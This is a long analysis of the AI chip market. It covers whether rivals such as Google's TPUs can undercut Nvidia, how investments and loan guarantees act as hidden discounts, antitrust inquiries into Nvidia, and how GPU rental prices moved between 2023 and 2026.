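Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have made less progress with their own chips. In late 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's program was struggling, leaving the company to rent out other firms' hardware at lower returns than Google earns on TPUs. Meta is developing chips with Broadcom but was also interested in buying TPUs. According to 财联社, OpenAI planned to start installing its Jalapeño chip in data centers in late 2026 and might later let other companies use it. Even Google and Amazon spend a considerable part of their budgets on Nvidia products, largely because their cloud customers ask for them.

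### Frontier models trained on other chips

Google trained Gemini 3, one of the best models of late 2025, entirely on TPUs, as it had all earlier versions of Gemini. This shows that a leading developer can carry out the most demanding training runs without Nvidia's chips.

Claude is a weaker example. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several types of hardware, including TPUs. According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, the company uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon remains its main training partner. Anthropic can move work between suppliers, which gives it a strong position in price negotiations, but it still buys from Nvidia.

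Both companies have unusual expertise. Google designed the TPU and wrote its software, and Anthropic hired people who had worked on it.

### The costs of switching

**Software.** Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, which works well with CUDA. For years, Google prioritized its own alternative, JAX, and PyTorch users had a much worse experience on TPUs. Some teams at Meta used TPUs between 2020 and 2023, but the company then canceled its contracts. Google has since been building TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU like any other device. In September 2026, TorchTPU was still in private testing, and a public release was planned for October.

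Bugs can also be harder to fix. As of late 2025, Google hadn't published the code of the compiler that translates programs for the TPU, so when something went wrong, outside users often couldn't find out why. Huang argues that CUDA, by contrast, has so many users that a developer can usually assume an error is in their own code.

Some models need extra engineering work to run well on TPUs. The Ironwood TPU multiplies numbers in blocks of 256 by 256 and fills any unused space with zeros. If one dimension of a calculation is only 64, the chip can do useful work at no more than 25% of its peak rate. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has this problem in its attention layers, while Nvidia's chips handle such shapes with little loss. Ibarra and colleagues say engineers can adapt a model that suits the TPU in weeks, but they must write new low-level code for one that doesn't before it can match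 Nvidia's chips.

Whether the work pays off depends mainly on the size of the bill. Renting B200s for the example run of 10^25 FLOP costs $11.4 million at $3.68 an hour. Saving 30% would pay for about seven engineers for a year at $500,000 each. Saving 30% on a $1.5 billion run would pay for 900 engineers.

AI may lower these costs. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI models should become good at writing low-level chip code, because a computer can quickly check whether the code works and how fast it runs. Huang replied that Nvidia already uses AI heavily for this and that customers will still need its engineers for quite some time. But if AI makes ordinary engineers much better at adapting software to other chips, Nvidia will lose some of the protection it gets from CUDA.

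Nvidia networks 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they can work almost like one large chip. Google networks up to 9,216 TPUs in a group, but links each directly to only six neighbors. Software that divides a model efficiently across one system may be slow on the other. Google hadn't released its software for training across several of these groups.

**Availability.** All the big clouds rent out Nvidia chips, and many kinds of company can operate them. Huang says most custom systems need their designer to operate them. Google's supply of TPUs has also depended on finding enough power, and Patel and colleagues say Google can take up to three years to negotiate a contract with a new data center supplier. Nvidia has invested in some smaller clouds, which gives them a reason not to offer rival chips.

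Nvidia's large customer base also reduces the risk of buying its chips. A company that finishes a training run early can rent or sell its GPUs to thousands of others, but far fewer would know how to use a rack of TPUs. A lower resale value raises the capital charge in a comparison of ownership costs.

### Could a free chip be too expensive?

Huang's claim about free chips dates to at least 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says even free AI chips from his competitors can't beat Nvidia's GPUs*. In his March 2026 keynote, he limited the claim to chips with "the wrong architecture" and gave the example of a one-gigawatt data center, which costs the same to build no matter which chips it holds.

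His figures allow a test of the claim. The empty site costs $2.7 billion a year. Nvidia's Blackwell hardware adds $6.0 billion a year at a 24% capital charge, for a total of $8.7 billion. With free hardware, the owner pays only the $2.7 billion, or 31% of the total. A free system therefore produces cheaper computation if it does more than 31% as much work per watt as Nvidia's, so by this measure Huang is right only about chips below that threshold.

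But when power is scarce, the owner also loses the revenue it could have earned with faster chips. Free hardware is then the better choice only if

Revenue lost to slower chips < yearly cost of Nvidia's hardware

The table applies this rule at the rental prices given earlier, assuming the site holds 464,000 Blackwell GPUs and rents them all out. It also shows the discount a rival would need if its hardware did 90% as much work per watt as Nvidia's.

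| Rental price per GPU-hour | Site's yearly revenue | Work per watt that free hardware must achieve, compared with Nvidia | Discount needed at 90% of Nvidia's work per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.14 (just covers costs) | $8.7 billion | 31% | 14% |
| $3.68 | $15.0 billion | 60% | 25% |
| $5.45 | $22.1 billion | 73% | 37% |
| $9.52 | $38.7 billion | 84% | 64% |

Huang's argument is much stronger during a shortage. At the highest rental price, free hardware that is 20% less efficient than Nvidia's is too expensive. The requirement is stricter if only the chips are free and the owner still has to pay for servers and networking. At $3.68 an hour, the rival chip then has to do at least 76% as much work per watt as Nvidia's.

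The last column also shows how scarcity and market power can reinforce each other. A 10% advantage in efficiency lets Nvidia charge a moderate premium when computation is cheap and a very large one when it is expensive. If rental prices fell, the same advantage would be worth less to buyers.

The argument doesn't rule out TPUs. Anthropic's order for one million of them was for somewhat more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. Even if they needed two gigawatts, each gigawatt would power 500,000 TPUs, slightly more than the number of Blackwell GPUs it could power. Each TPU's peak speed is about 10% lower, so a gigawatt of TPUs would provide 97% as much computation at peak as a gigawatt of Blackwells. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems may widen the gap, but Google has newer chips too, including one designed specifically for training.

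Nvidia's own old chips are another reason to doubt the literal claim, since they are effectively free to an owner that has already paid for them. Huang says Blackwell does 35 to 50 times as much inference work per watt as Hopper. If that applied to most work, anyone short of power should be rushing to replace Hopper chips. Instead, customers have been renewing Hopper rentals at higher prices, and Huang has boasted that the cloud price of the even older Ampere chips was rising. This is partly because new chips are hard to get, but the old ones are clearly still worth the electricity they use.

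### What a follower with a small team could use

The easiest option for a small team is to rent Nvidia chips. The team can hire people who already know CUDA, start from public code and switch cloud providers if it finds a better price. It pays both Nvidia's margin and the cloud provider's, but it avoids most of the engineering.

Renting TPUs is the most plausible alternative for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If Ironwood has about the same peak speed as a B200 and runs at 40% of it, 2,048 chips could finish the run in about two months. Google's cloud supports groups of that size, so a team wouldn't need the unpublished software for connecting several larger groups. The team could also choose a model design that suits the TPU from the start, which is much easier than adapting an existing one.

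The price would be less attractive than Anthropic's. Suppose a follower can rent a B200 for $3.68 an hour and use it at 40% of its peak:

| TPU rental price | TPU utilization | Cost of the run compared with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 40% | 57% lower |
| $1.60 | 20% | 13% lower |
| $3.20 | 40% | 13% lower |
| $3.20 | 20% | 74% higher |

The follower can tolerate either a price twice Anthropic's or half the utilization, but not both. A 2025 inference benchmark illustrates the danger, finding that the previous generation of TPU did a fifth as much work per dollar as Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues reject the result because the benchmark used a list price of $2.70 an hour, which no major customer pays, and public software that was only a few months old. Those objections are fair, but a small new customer might well have paid closer to the list price and used the same software.

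Trainium is similarly cheaper but requires more engineering. AMD's chips run PyTorch and are easier to buy outright, so they may suit a follower that wants its own data center, provided the discount makes up for their lower sustained speed.

Buying TPUs in bulk is less realistic. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's expanded order for 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 depends on the company's continued commercial success, and few followers could offer Google or Broadcom comparable business. Designing a chip makes even less sense for a single capped run. The example run would cost an owner of the chips $5.7 million, and the savings would not cover even a small part of the design cost.

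## Discounts, investment deals and antitrust inquiries

Google and Anthropic can turn down Nvidia's price because they have other chips to use. Most of what such customers gain from this bargaining power stays private, and some of it never appears as a lower price. The price a follower pays could therefore differ from a leading lab's by much more than public prices suggest.

### What list prices and margins leave out

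Ordinary discounts make list prices misleading, but they don't distort reported margins. If Nvidia sells a $35,000 chip for $30,000, it records $30,000 of revenue, so its 75% gross margin already reflects all discounts and rebates. The margin is an average, however, so it doesn't show whether some customers pay less than others. If a chip costs $8,750 to make and Nvidia sells half of its chips for $30,000 and half for $40,000, its gross margin is 75%, the same as if every customer had paid $35,000.

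A seller can also help a customer in ways that leave the gross margin unchanged. It can buy shares in the customer, guarantee the customer's rent or loans, promise to rent back unused chips, or deliver sooner. Under US accounting rules, shares that a seller gives to a customer generally count as a price reduction and lower the seller's revenue, while shares that it buys from the customer at a fair price count as an investment and leave revenue unchanged. AMD has used the first method with OpenAI, and Nvidia has used the second.

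### OpenAI's reported saving of 30%

In November 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before using any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described this as a discount OpenAI had negotiated. But Patel and colleagues argued in their analysis that Nvidia invests in leading labs instead of cutting prices, because cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm its shareholders.

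The terms of the deal at the time give roughly the same number. Nvidia's listed highlights for that autumn included a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. The companies had announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems came into use, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That is 30% of $33 billion per gigawatt, a figure between the $25 billion Nvidia takes in per gigawatt of Blackwell and Epoch AI's $38 billion for a complete site.

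If this is how the figure arose, it counts all of Nvidia's investment as a saving. But OpenAI would have given Nvidia shares in return, so the full 30% would be a discount only if those shares were worthless.

The figure is also out of date, because in February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia that replaced the larger plan. Spread over 10 gigawatts, that is $3 billion per gigawatt, or 9% of the same $33 billion.

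Neither company has published what OpenAI pays for its chips. In response to the broader accusation that Nvidia funds its own customers, its finance team argued in late 2025 that its investments were small compared with its revenue. That argument is weaker now. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*.

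### How an investment can work as a discount

An investment lowers the customer's real cost only to the extent that the seller overpays for the shares:

Real discount = (amount invested − value of the shares) / price of the hardware

Suppose a lab buys $25 billion of hardware that costs Nvidia $6.25 billion to make, and Nvidia buys $10 billion of the lab's shares. The last column shows what Nvidia's gross margin on the sale would be if it gave the same discount by cutting the price instead.

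| What the shares are worth | Lab's real saving | Real discount | Gross margin after an equal price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | 0% | 75% |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | 8% | 73% |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 69% |
| $0 | $10 billion | 40% | 58% |

With the investment, Nvidia can report a gross margin of 75% in all four cases. Any loss on the shares appears later, and below gross profit in its accounts.

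So far there is little sign that Nvidia is overpaying for its investments. Osmonbekov reports net gains of $1.8 billion on Nvidia's shareholdings in the October quarter, even after a $1 billion loss on stakes in companies without publicly traded shares. SoftBank, which had much less to gain from OpenAI's chip purchases, put as much money into OpenAI's February funding round as Nvidia did. But the valuations of private AI labs depend partly on how easily the labs can raise money, and Nvidia is one of their investors.

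Even at a fair price, the investment can help both sides. The lab gets money it might have struggled to raise elsewhere. If it couldn't have bought the hardware otherwise, Nvidia takes in $25 billion after spending $16.25 billion on shares and production, so it comes out $8.75 billion ahead even if the shares become worthless. When factories are full, this gain mostly disappears, because another customer would have bought the same chips. During a shortage, Nvidia is then more likely to be investing for later benefits, such as keeping a lab's software on CUDA.

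Anthropic's case fits that explanation. In October 2025, it confirmed its order for a million TPUs. The next month, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic would run its models on Nvidia's systems for the first time. Nvidia later reported that Anthropic was using those systems to expand on Microsoft's cloud. The timing doesn't prove that the TPU order caused the investment, but Nvidia was clearly willing to invest in a company that had ordered a competitor's chips.

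### AMD's warrants

AMD's deal with OpenAI is closer to an ordinary discount. Under the terms AMD filed in October 2025, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, earning them in stages as it buys up to six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators. OpenAI also has to meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price has to reach a series of targets ending at $600.

If OpenAI earned every share and the price was $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. If AMD charged $20 billion for a gigawatt of hardware, OpenAI would get back 80% of what it paid, at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, who would own a smaller part of the company. At a lower share price, OpenAI would receive fewer shares and each would be worth less, so the discount could be much smaller.

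OpenAI earns the first shares once AMD has delivered a full gigawatt of accelerators. AMD planned to start those deliveries in the second half of 2026 and had almost certainly not finished them by the end of September. A gigawatt of accelerators should bring in well over $10 billion, and AMD's total data-center revenue for the July–September quarter was $8.5 billion.

### Guarantees for cloud companies

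Nvidia also supports neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for neoclouds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, divides that total into up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centers, disclosed by the July quarter, and over $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest in AI clouds. Lenders usually won't finance the whole price of the chips, so Nvidia's equity covers part of the rest. Nvidia also promises to pay the rent if a tenant defaults, or to rent computing capacity itself, which makes lenders more willing to fund the data centers.

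A guarantee acts as a discount by lowering the borrower's interest rate. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a large neocloud, yielded over 15% in October 2026. If a guarantee reduced the rate on a five-year loan from 15% to 10%, the borrower's yearly payments would fall by 12%, the same saving as a 12% cut in the price of whatever the loan financed.

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports the Ohio campus that will house hardware for OpenAI. In July SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible guarantee of $250 billion. By November Nvidia's guarantees totaled $118 billion, including $105 billion for the Ohio campus, and it had a further $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds. Nvidia doesn't expect to pay most of this. If the chance of default were 10% and Nvidia lost half of the $105 billion in a default, the expected cost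 would be about $5 billion, or 3% of the roughly $170 billion of hardware it might sell there.

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that these arrangements leave Nvidia "double exposed", because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. The guarantees add a third exposure, since tenants are most likely to default during such a slump.

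### Whether Nvidia's money buys exclusivity

Patel and colleagues name seven cloud companies that Nvidia has invested in: CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale. They say TPUs, AMD's GPUs and even Arista's network switches are off limits in these companies' data centers. As they describe it, there is no written ban, but a cloud that hosts TPUs might lose its place in the queue for Nvidia's newest chips.

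The claim is too strong as a general rule. Crusoe announced in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD's accelerators. But that is small next to what neoclouds spend on Nvidia's chips, and a company that fears losing its place in the queue could still buy some rival hardware.

The evidence of exclusivity is stronger at the Ohio campus. Nvidia states in its filings that the site will host only Nvidia infrastructure, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI. Nvidia has an understandable reason to insist on this, because as guarantor it could otherwise have to pay rent on a building full of AMD's chips. But the restriction closes 4.25 gigawatts of capacity to rivals for a long time.

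Nvidia generally answers such complaints by saying that it "wins on merit" and obeys the law, as Fortune (2024) reported. It has also said that customers are free to choose the product that suits them best. Yet it seems to take the legal risk seriously. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) reports that Nvidia introduced deals to finance clouds in return for a share of their revenue, then halted them less than two months later. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) also links Nvidia's financing of neoclouds to the risk of a lawsuit.

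### The US investigation

The US Department of Justice began investigating Nvidia under President Biden. In August 2024 The Information reported allegations that Nvidia had threatened to punish customers who also bought from its competitors. A month later, according to Fortune (2024), Bloomberg reported that the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia said it had checked with the department and had received no subpoena, Lawler writes in *The Nvidia AI antitrust investigation is ‘escalating,’ reports Bloomberg*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in an article republished by The Edge Singapore, that officials were concerned about whether Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and whether it penalized customers who didn't use its AI chips exclusively.

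The investigation was still open in late October 2026, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and its sales methods, including possible pressure on buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials are also asking whether buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models, would give Nvidia control over how models reach users.

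Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a startup that designed its own AI chips. It also hired Groq's top executives but didn't buy the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that department officials want to know whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Of the allegations, this one bears most directly on prices, because such an arrangement could raise the real price of a chip without changing the quoted one. Suppose a buyer values a chip at $40,000 during a shortage and Nvidia quotes $35,000. If the buyer must also take $6,000 of networking equipment that a rival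 would sell for $3,000, the chip really costs $38,000. The buyer still accepts, because that is less than the $40,000 the chip is worth to it.

Tying sales together in this way would also weaken Huang's claim that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers would in effect be paying for their place in the queue.

The public evidence is thin. It is mostly anonymous press accounts and includes no contracts, internal messages or customer prices. The Justice Department has not filed a lawsuit. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, counts three department matters that could involve Nvidia, only one of which is about antitrust. BFM Bourse's *Nvidia : Aucune enquête formelle du ministère américain sur Jensen Huang* reports that none was a formal investigation of Huang himself, and that he has returned as chief executive after an intervention by President Trump.

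### Europe and China

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case about Nvidia itself. In 2024 the French competition authority published a study that warned of the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. In July 2026 the official in charge of investigations said the case was nearing its end but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The 2024 study is the most substantial public document from any of these inquiries. Dependence on a product isn't illegal by itself, so the authority would have to show that Nvidia abused its position.

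An article in The Edge Singapore describes the European Union's inquiry, begun in 2023, as an early-stage look at alleged abuses in AI chips. The European Commission has not announced charges. In December 2024 the Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use their chips more fully. The US Justice Department has also examined the purchase.

China is the only one of the four to have announced a finding against Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment (Fortune (2025)). Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and barred it from forcing them to buy GPUs and networking equipment together.

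Fox Business' *China says Nvidia violated antitrust law* reported that the regulator gave no details and didn't say whether it would impose a penalty. The regulator moved the case to a further stage of investigation during trade talks between Chinese and US officials, and MLex's *China announces escalation of Nvidia probe during US trade talks in Spain* (2025) interpreted the timing as strategic. In The Standard's *Nvidia says complies with law after China antitrust finding*, Nvidia says it obeys the law and refers to the effect of export controls. US rules prevented it from selling its best chips in China, so any failure to supply them is weak evidence of market power.

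These inquiries are therefore weak evidence about how much of Nvidia's margin comes from excluding competitors. They identify plausible methods, especially tying and the threat of slower delivery, but no authority has published an estimate of what customers overpaid.

### Who gets better terms

A customer's bargaining power depends on what it would save by leaving. If a rival's system does the same work for less, the largest discount the customer can credibly demand is roughly:

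Largest credible discount = saving on the rival system − (cost of switching / size of the bill)

Suppose switching to the rival would save a lab 30% of its bill, but adapting the software would cost $20 million. A lab with a bill of $1.5 billion can credibly ask for a discount of almost 29%, while one with a bill of $100 million can ask for 10%. Below about $67 million, a lab can't credibly threaten to switch, because switching would cost more than it saves. A follower that spends $11.4 million renting chips for a single run is far below that point.

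A new follower may do a little better than the formula suggests, since it has no old software to adapt. Several followers could also pool their orders, and six runs of that size would together just pass the threshold. But Nvidia has other reasons to favor large labs. Their choices influence which chips other developers learn to use, and their shares might become very valuable. Kress told analysts that Nvidia finances data centers only for selected customers, after closely examining each company's strength and plans. A small state agency training one model is unlikely to qualify.

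Whether followers benefit from a discount depends on its form. If the threat of TPUs had led Nvidia to cut its list prices by 30%, followers would have paid less too. When Nvidia instead invests in the lab that made the threat, the price for followers doesn't change. Neoclouds may still pass some of the benefit on to followers by charging lower rents, if Nvidia's guarantees reduce their interest costs and they have to compete for customers.

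Nvidia's accounts can't show how much prices differ between buyers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the latest quarter's data-center revenue into $60.1 billion from the giant cloud companies and $47.5 billion from all other buyers, including AI clouds. The growth rates imply that the second group's share rose from 31% to 44% in a year. If that group paid 10% more for the same products, the shift would have raised Nvidia's gross margin by only about 0.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of other changes.

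Most evidence on what small firms pay comes from rental prices. For instance, Google's list price for an older TPU was well above Anthropic's estimated rate for the newest one. Posted rental prices for Nvidia's chips show what a small firm can expect to pay, but not what a large lab pays under a private contract.

Governments sometimes publish the cost of a whole supercomputer. In 2023, the EU's supercomputing body signed a €273 million contract for JUPITER, a machine in Germany with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines a Hopper GPU with an ordinary processor. That is about €11,400 per chip, including the rest of the machine, when companies were reportedly paying $25,000 or more for a Hopper GPU alone. Britain announced £225 million for Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 of the same chips, or about £41,300 per chip. The British figure probably covers more than the computer,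 so the gap is a poor measure of price discrimination. JUPITER's price suggests that a government can get a very good deal on a large and prestigious order, but 24,000 chips is many times what a follower needs for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

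## How prices moved when demand fell or a rival arrived

Many of the prices that accelerator buyers pay are private, but rental prices and company accounts show how several chip markets responded to sudden changes. In theory, a price raised by scarcity should drop quickly once demand falls or supply catches up, while a seller with market power can hold its price by producing less. None of the episodes below is a clean experiment, because other things changed at the same time.

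### What it cost to rent an H100

The H100 is the main chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation. SemiAnalysis publishes two series of H100 rental prices. One covers one-year contracts and comes from a monthly survey of over 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. The other is a composite index of prices from across the market. The last column of the table comes from Nvidia's quarterly reports.

| Period | One-year contract, per hour (middle half of prices) | Composite index | Nvidia's gross margin at about that time |
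|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | 65–70% |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 | 74–76% |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 | 75% |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 | 73% |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 | 72% |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 | 73% |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 | 75% |

Between early 2023 and October 2025, the midpoint of the range of H100 contract prices fell by 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70 an hour. By Matsuoka's formula, owning an H100 bought for $25,000 to $30,000 costs $1.39 to $1.61 an hour. Renters therefore went from paying about twice the cost of ownership to paying only slightly more than it. The formula leaves out interest, so some cloud companies were probably losing money on new contracts by October 2025.

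When a shortage ends, sellers in a competitive market should compete on price. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), cloud companies with plenty of chips did so to keep them in use before the next generation arrived. Even Amazon, the largest cloud company, cut its prices for Nvidia GPUs by up to 45% in June 2025.

Nvidia's margin did not fall when rents did. It rose from 65% in the quarter to April 2023 to 78% a year later, partly because data-center products grew from 60% to 87% of its revenue, and then settled between 72% and 75%. This is only weak evidence of market power, because demand for new chips never fell. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew more than fivefold in that first year. Rents fell because the supply of installed chips caught up with demand for chip-hours, but Nvidia could still sell everything it made.

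### The rise in rents in 2026

One-year contracts to rent H100s rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, though most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise largely to demand from image and video generation, open-weight models, and coding agents such as Claude Code.

Limited supply also raised the rent on old chips. As memory prices soared, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. The higher cost of new chips led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new data centers, which left less capacity to compete with the old chips.

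SemiAnalysis helps arrange some rentals, so it has a stake in the market. Rental prices clearly rose, but Chinese industry sources put the increase at 20–30% rather than almost 40%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026).

The increase hardly showed in the composite index, which moved from $2.84 to $2.80. Cloud companies seldom change the posted price of chips that customers can rent without a contract, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. By February 2026, no H100s were left to rent on those terms. A follower that budgets from posted prices might be unable to get any chips at those prices.

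Rents for newer chips rose much more. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, on an index from Ornn, a company that tracks rental transactions. EconoTimes reported a rent of $9.52 by late November. At that rate, an owner who paid $35,000 for the chip and $17,500 for the rest of the system would recover the investment in eight months. Most chips earn less because their owners rented them out earlier on long contracts.

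By the middle of the year few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and SemiAnalysis (2026) found some asking for up to 100% of the contract's value in advance. That could be enough to buy the whole cluster, so the renter was in effect financing the neocloud's hardware.

Rents for old chips rose too. Sternstein (2026), in the investment firm a16z's newsletter *Charts of the Week*, found in October that every chip in Ornn's series, including the A100 from 2020, cost more to rent than in January. Rents were 9–143% higher, depending on the chip, than if they had fallen steadily to zero over six years. One reason, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, is that open-weight models run well on older hardware and can complete a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. However, the median posted price for the oldest group of chips in Sarı's data fell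 from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

### The first signs of a fall

In November 2026, rents for the newest chips began to drop. The contract price of the B300 fell 10% that month, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). In Ornn's transaction data for November 24, the price of the B300 was 24% below its October peak. The H200 was 16% below its November peak, and the B200 was 9% below its November peak.

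Parekh points to supply, and nothing suggests that people had started using AI less. New US rules stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which leaves more for everyone else. JPMorgan also expects shipments of AI chips to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. The new price is close to what its largest customers already paid, so small customers had been paying 25–55% more. If the report is right, weaker demand first removed the premium that small customers paid.

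SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper but that large, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). He rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in that being true. But 金融界 reported that he was also looking to rent more chips for SpaceX's own models, which suggests that the company did not expect a glut.

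Meanwhile, Nvidia was still planning to raise its prices in early 2027. Rents can fall for some months without affecting Nvidia's prices. A lasting fall would eventually matter to Nvidia, because cloud companies decide how many chips to buy based on what they can earn from them.

### What the swings meant for the cost of a run

An H100 can do about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that peak, the example run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million chip-hours. The run would have cost $21 million on a one-year contract in early 2023, $12 million in October 2025 and $16.5 million in March 2026.

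The prices available for late 2026 are of a different kind. In mid-October, the average H100 transaction price was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The run would cost the follower $19 million at the average transaction price or $25 million at the median advertised price.

The choice of chip affects the cost even more. In late November the H200 rented for $6.88 an hour and the H100 for $2.95, although they have the same arithmetic speed and differ mainly in memory. The run would cost $21 million on H100s, $29 million on B200s and $48 million on H200s. Buyers who serve large models need memory and had bid up the price of chips with more of it, but a follower that only wants to train can use cheaper chips with less memory. This assumes that its model fits comfortably on them, which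 takes some extra engineering.

### Separating write-downs from price cuts

Rental prices fell in 2023–2025 because supply grew. To see what happens to a chip vendor when its customers disappear, it is necessary to look at older slumps. Gross margins can fall in a slump because of price cuts or because of write-downs of unsold chips, like the one Nvidia took on the H20. Companies report large write-downs, so it is possible to add them back:

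Margin without write-downs = (gross profit + write-downs) / revenue

The table does this for three shocks to Nvidia and one to Micron, the American memory maker, using their quarterly reports.

| Shock | Fall in sales | Gross margin before | Lowest margin | Lowest margin without write-downs | Quarters from the low until the margin recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, cryptocurrency slump of 2018 | Gaming revenue down 46% in one quarter | 64.5% | 54.7% | 60.5% | 4 |
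| Nvidia, cryptocurrency slump of 2022 | Gaming revenue down 57% in two quarters | 65.5% | 43.5% | 63.5% | 4 |
| Nvidia, H20 license requirement of 2025 | About $8 billion of expected sales lost in one quarter | 73.0% | 60.5% | 71% | 2 |
| Micron, memory slump of 2022–2023 | Total revenue down 57% in three quarters | 46.7% | −32.7% | 6% | 11 |

Write-downs explain most of the fall in Nvidia's margin each time, while Micron's would have collapsed without them.

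### The cryptocurrency slumps

Until 2022, people could mine the cryptocurrency ether, earning it by running calculations on graphics cards. When ether was expensive, miners bought so many cards that gamers often had to pay far more than Nvidia's suggested price. The price of ether fell by over 90% during 2018, and miners stopped buying. Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion to $0.95 billion.

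Besides miners, Nvidia blamed a weak Chinese economy and disappointing sales of its new cards. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of its growth had come from mining, and the US securities regulator later fined Nvidia $5.5 million for not telling investors that mining was a significant part of that growth.

In September 2018, after the slump had begun, Nvidia launched its next generation at higher prices. The suggested price of the RTX 2080 was $699, compared with $599 for its predecessor two years earlier, and the price of the top gaming card rose from $699 to $999. Nvidia kept these prices through the worst quarter. It effectively lowered them in July 2019 by releasing improved cards at the old prices, within days of AMD's launch of a competing series. AMD responded by cutting the price of its new card from $449 to $399 before it went on sale. Competition from AMD seems to have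 lowered prices more in a week than the loss of almost half of Nvidia's gaming revenue had in nine months.

The 2022 slump was larger. Ether lost most of its value again, and that September its network switched to a system that doesn't need mining. Gamers were also buying less after the pandemic. Prices fell this time, at least for cards that Nvidia and its partners had already made. The RTX 3090 Ti launched in March at $1,999 and cost about $1,100 by the end of summer. Nvidia paid for some of these cuts through programs with its partners. Miners also sold their used cards, which competed with new ones.

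For several months, Nvidia then deliberately sold fewer chips to distributors than they were selling to customers, so that they could clear their stocks. In November it launched the RTX 4080 at $1,199, although the equivalent card of the previous generation had cost $699. AMD offered a competing card at $999 from December, and Nvidia came down to $999 in January 2024.

This is close to what theory predicts for a single seller that has already paid for its supply. A group of small competing vendors could not have agreed to restrict supply to the distributors.

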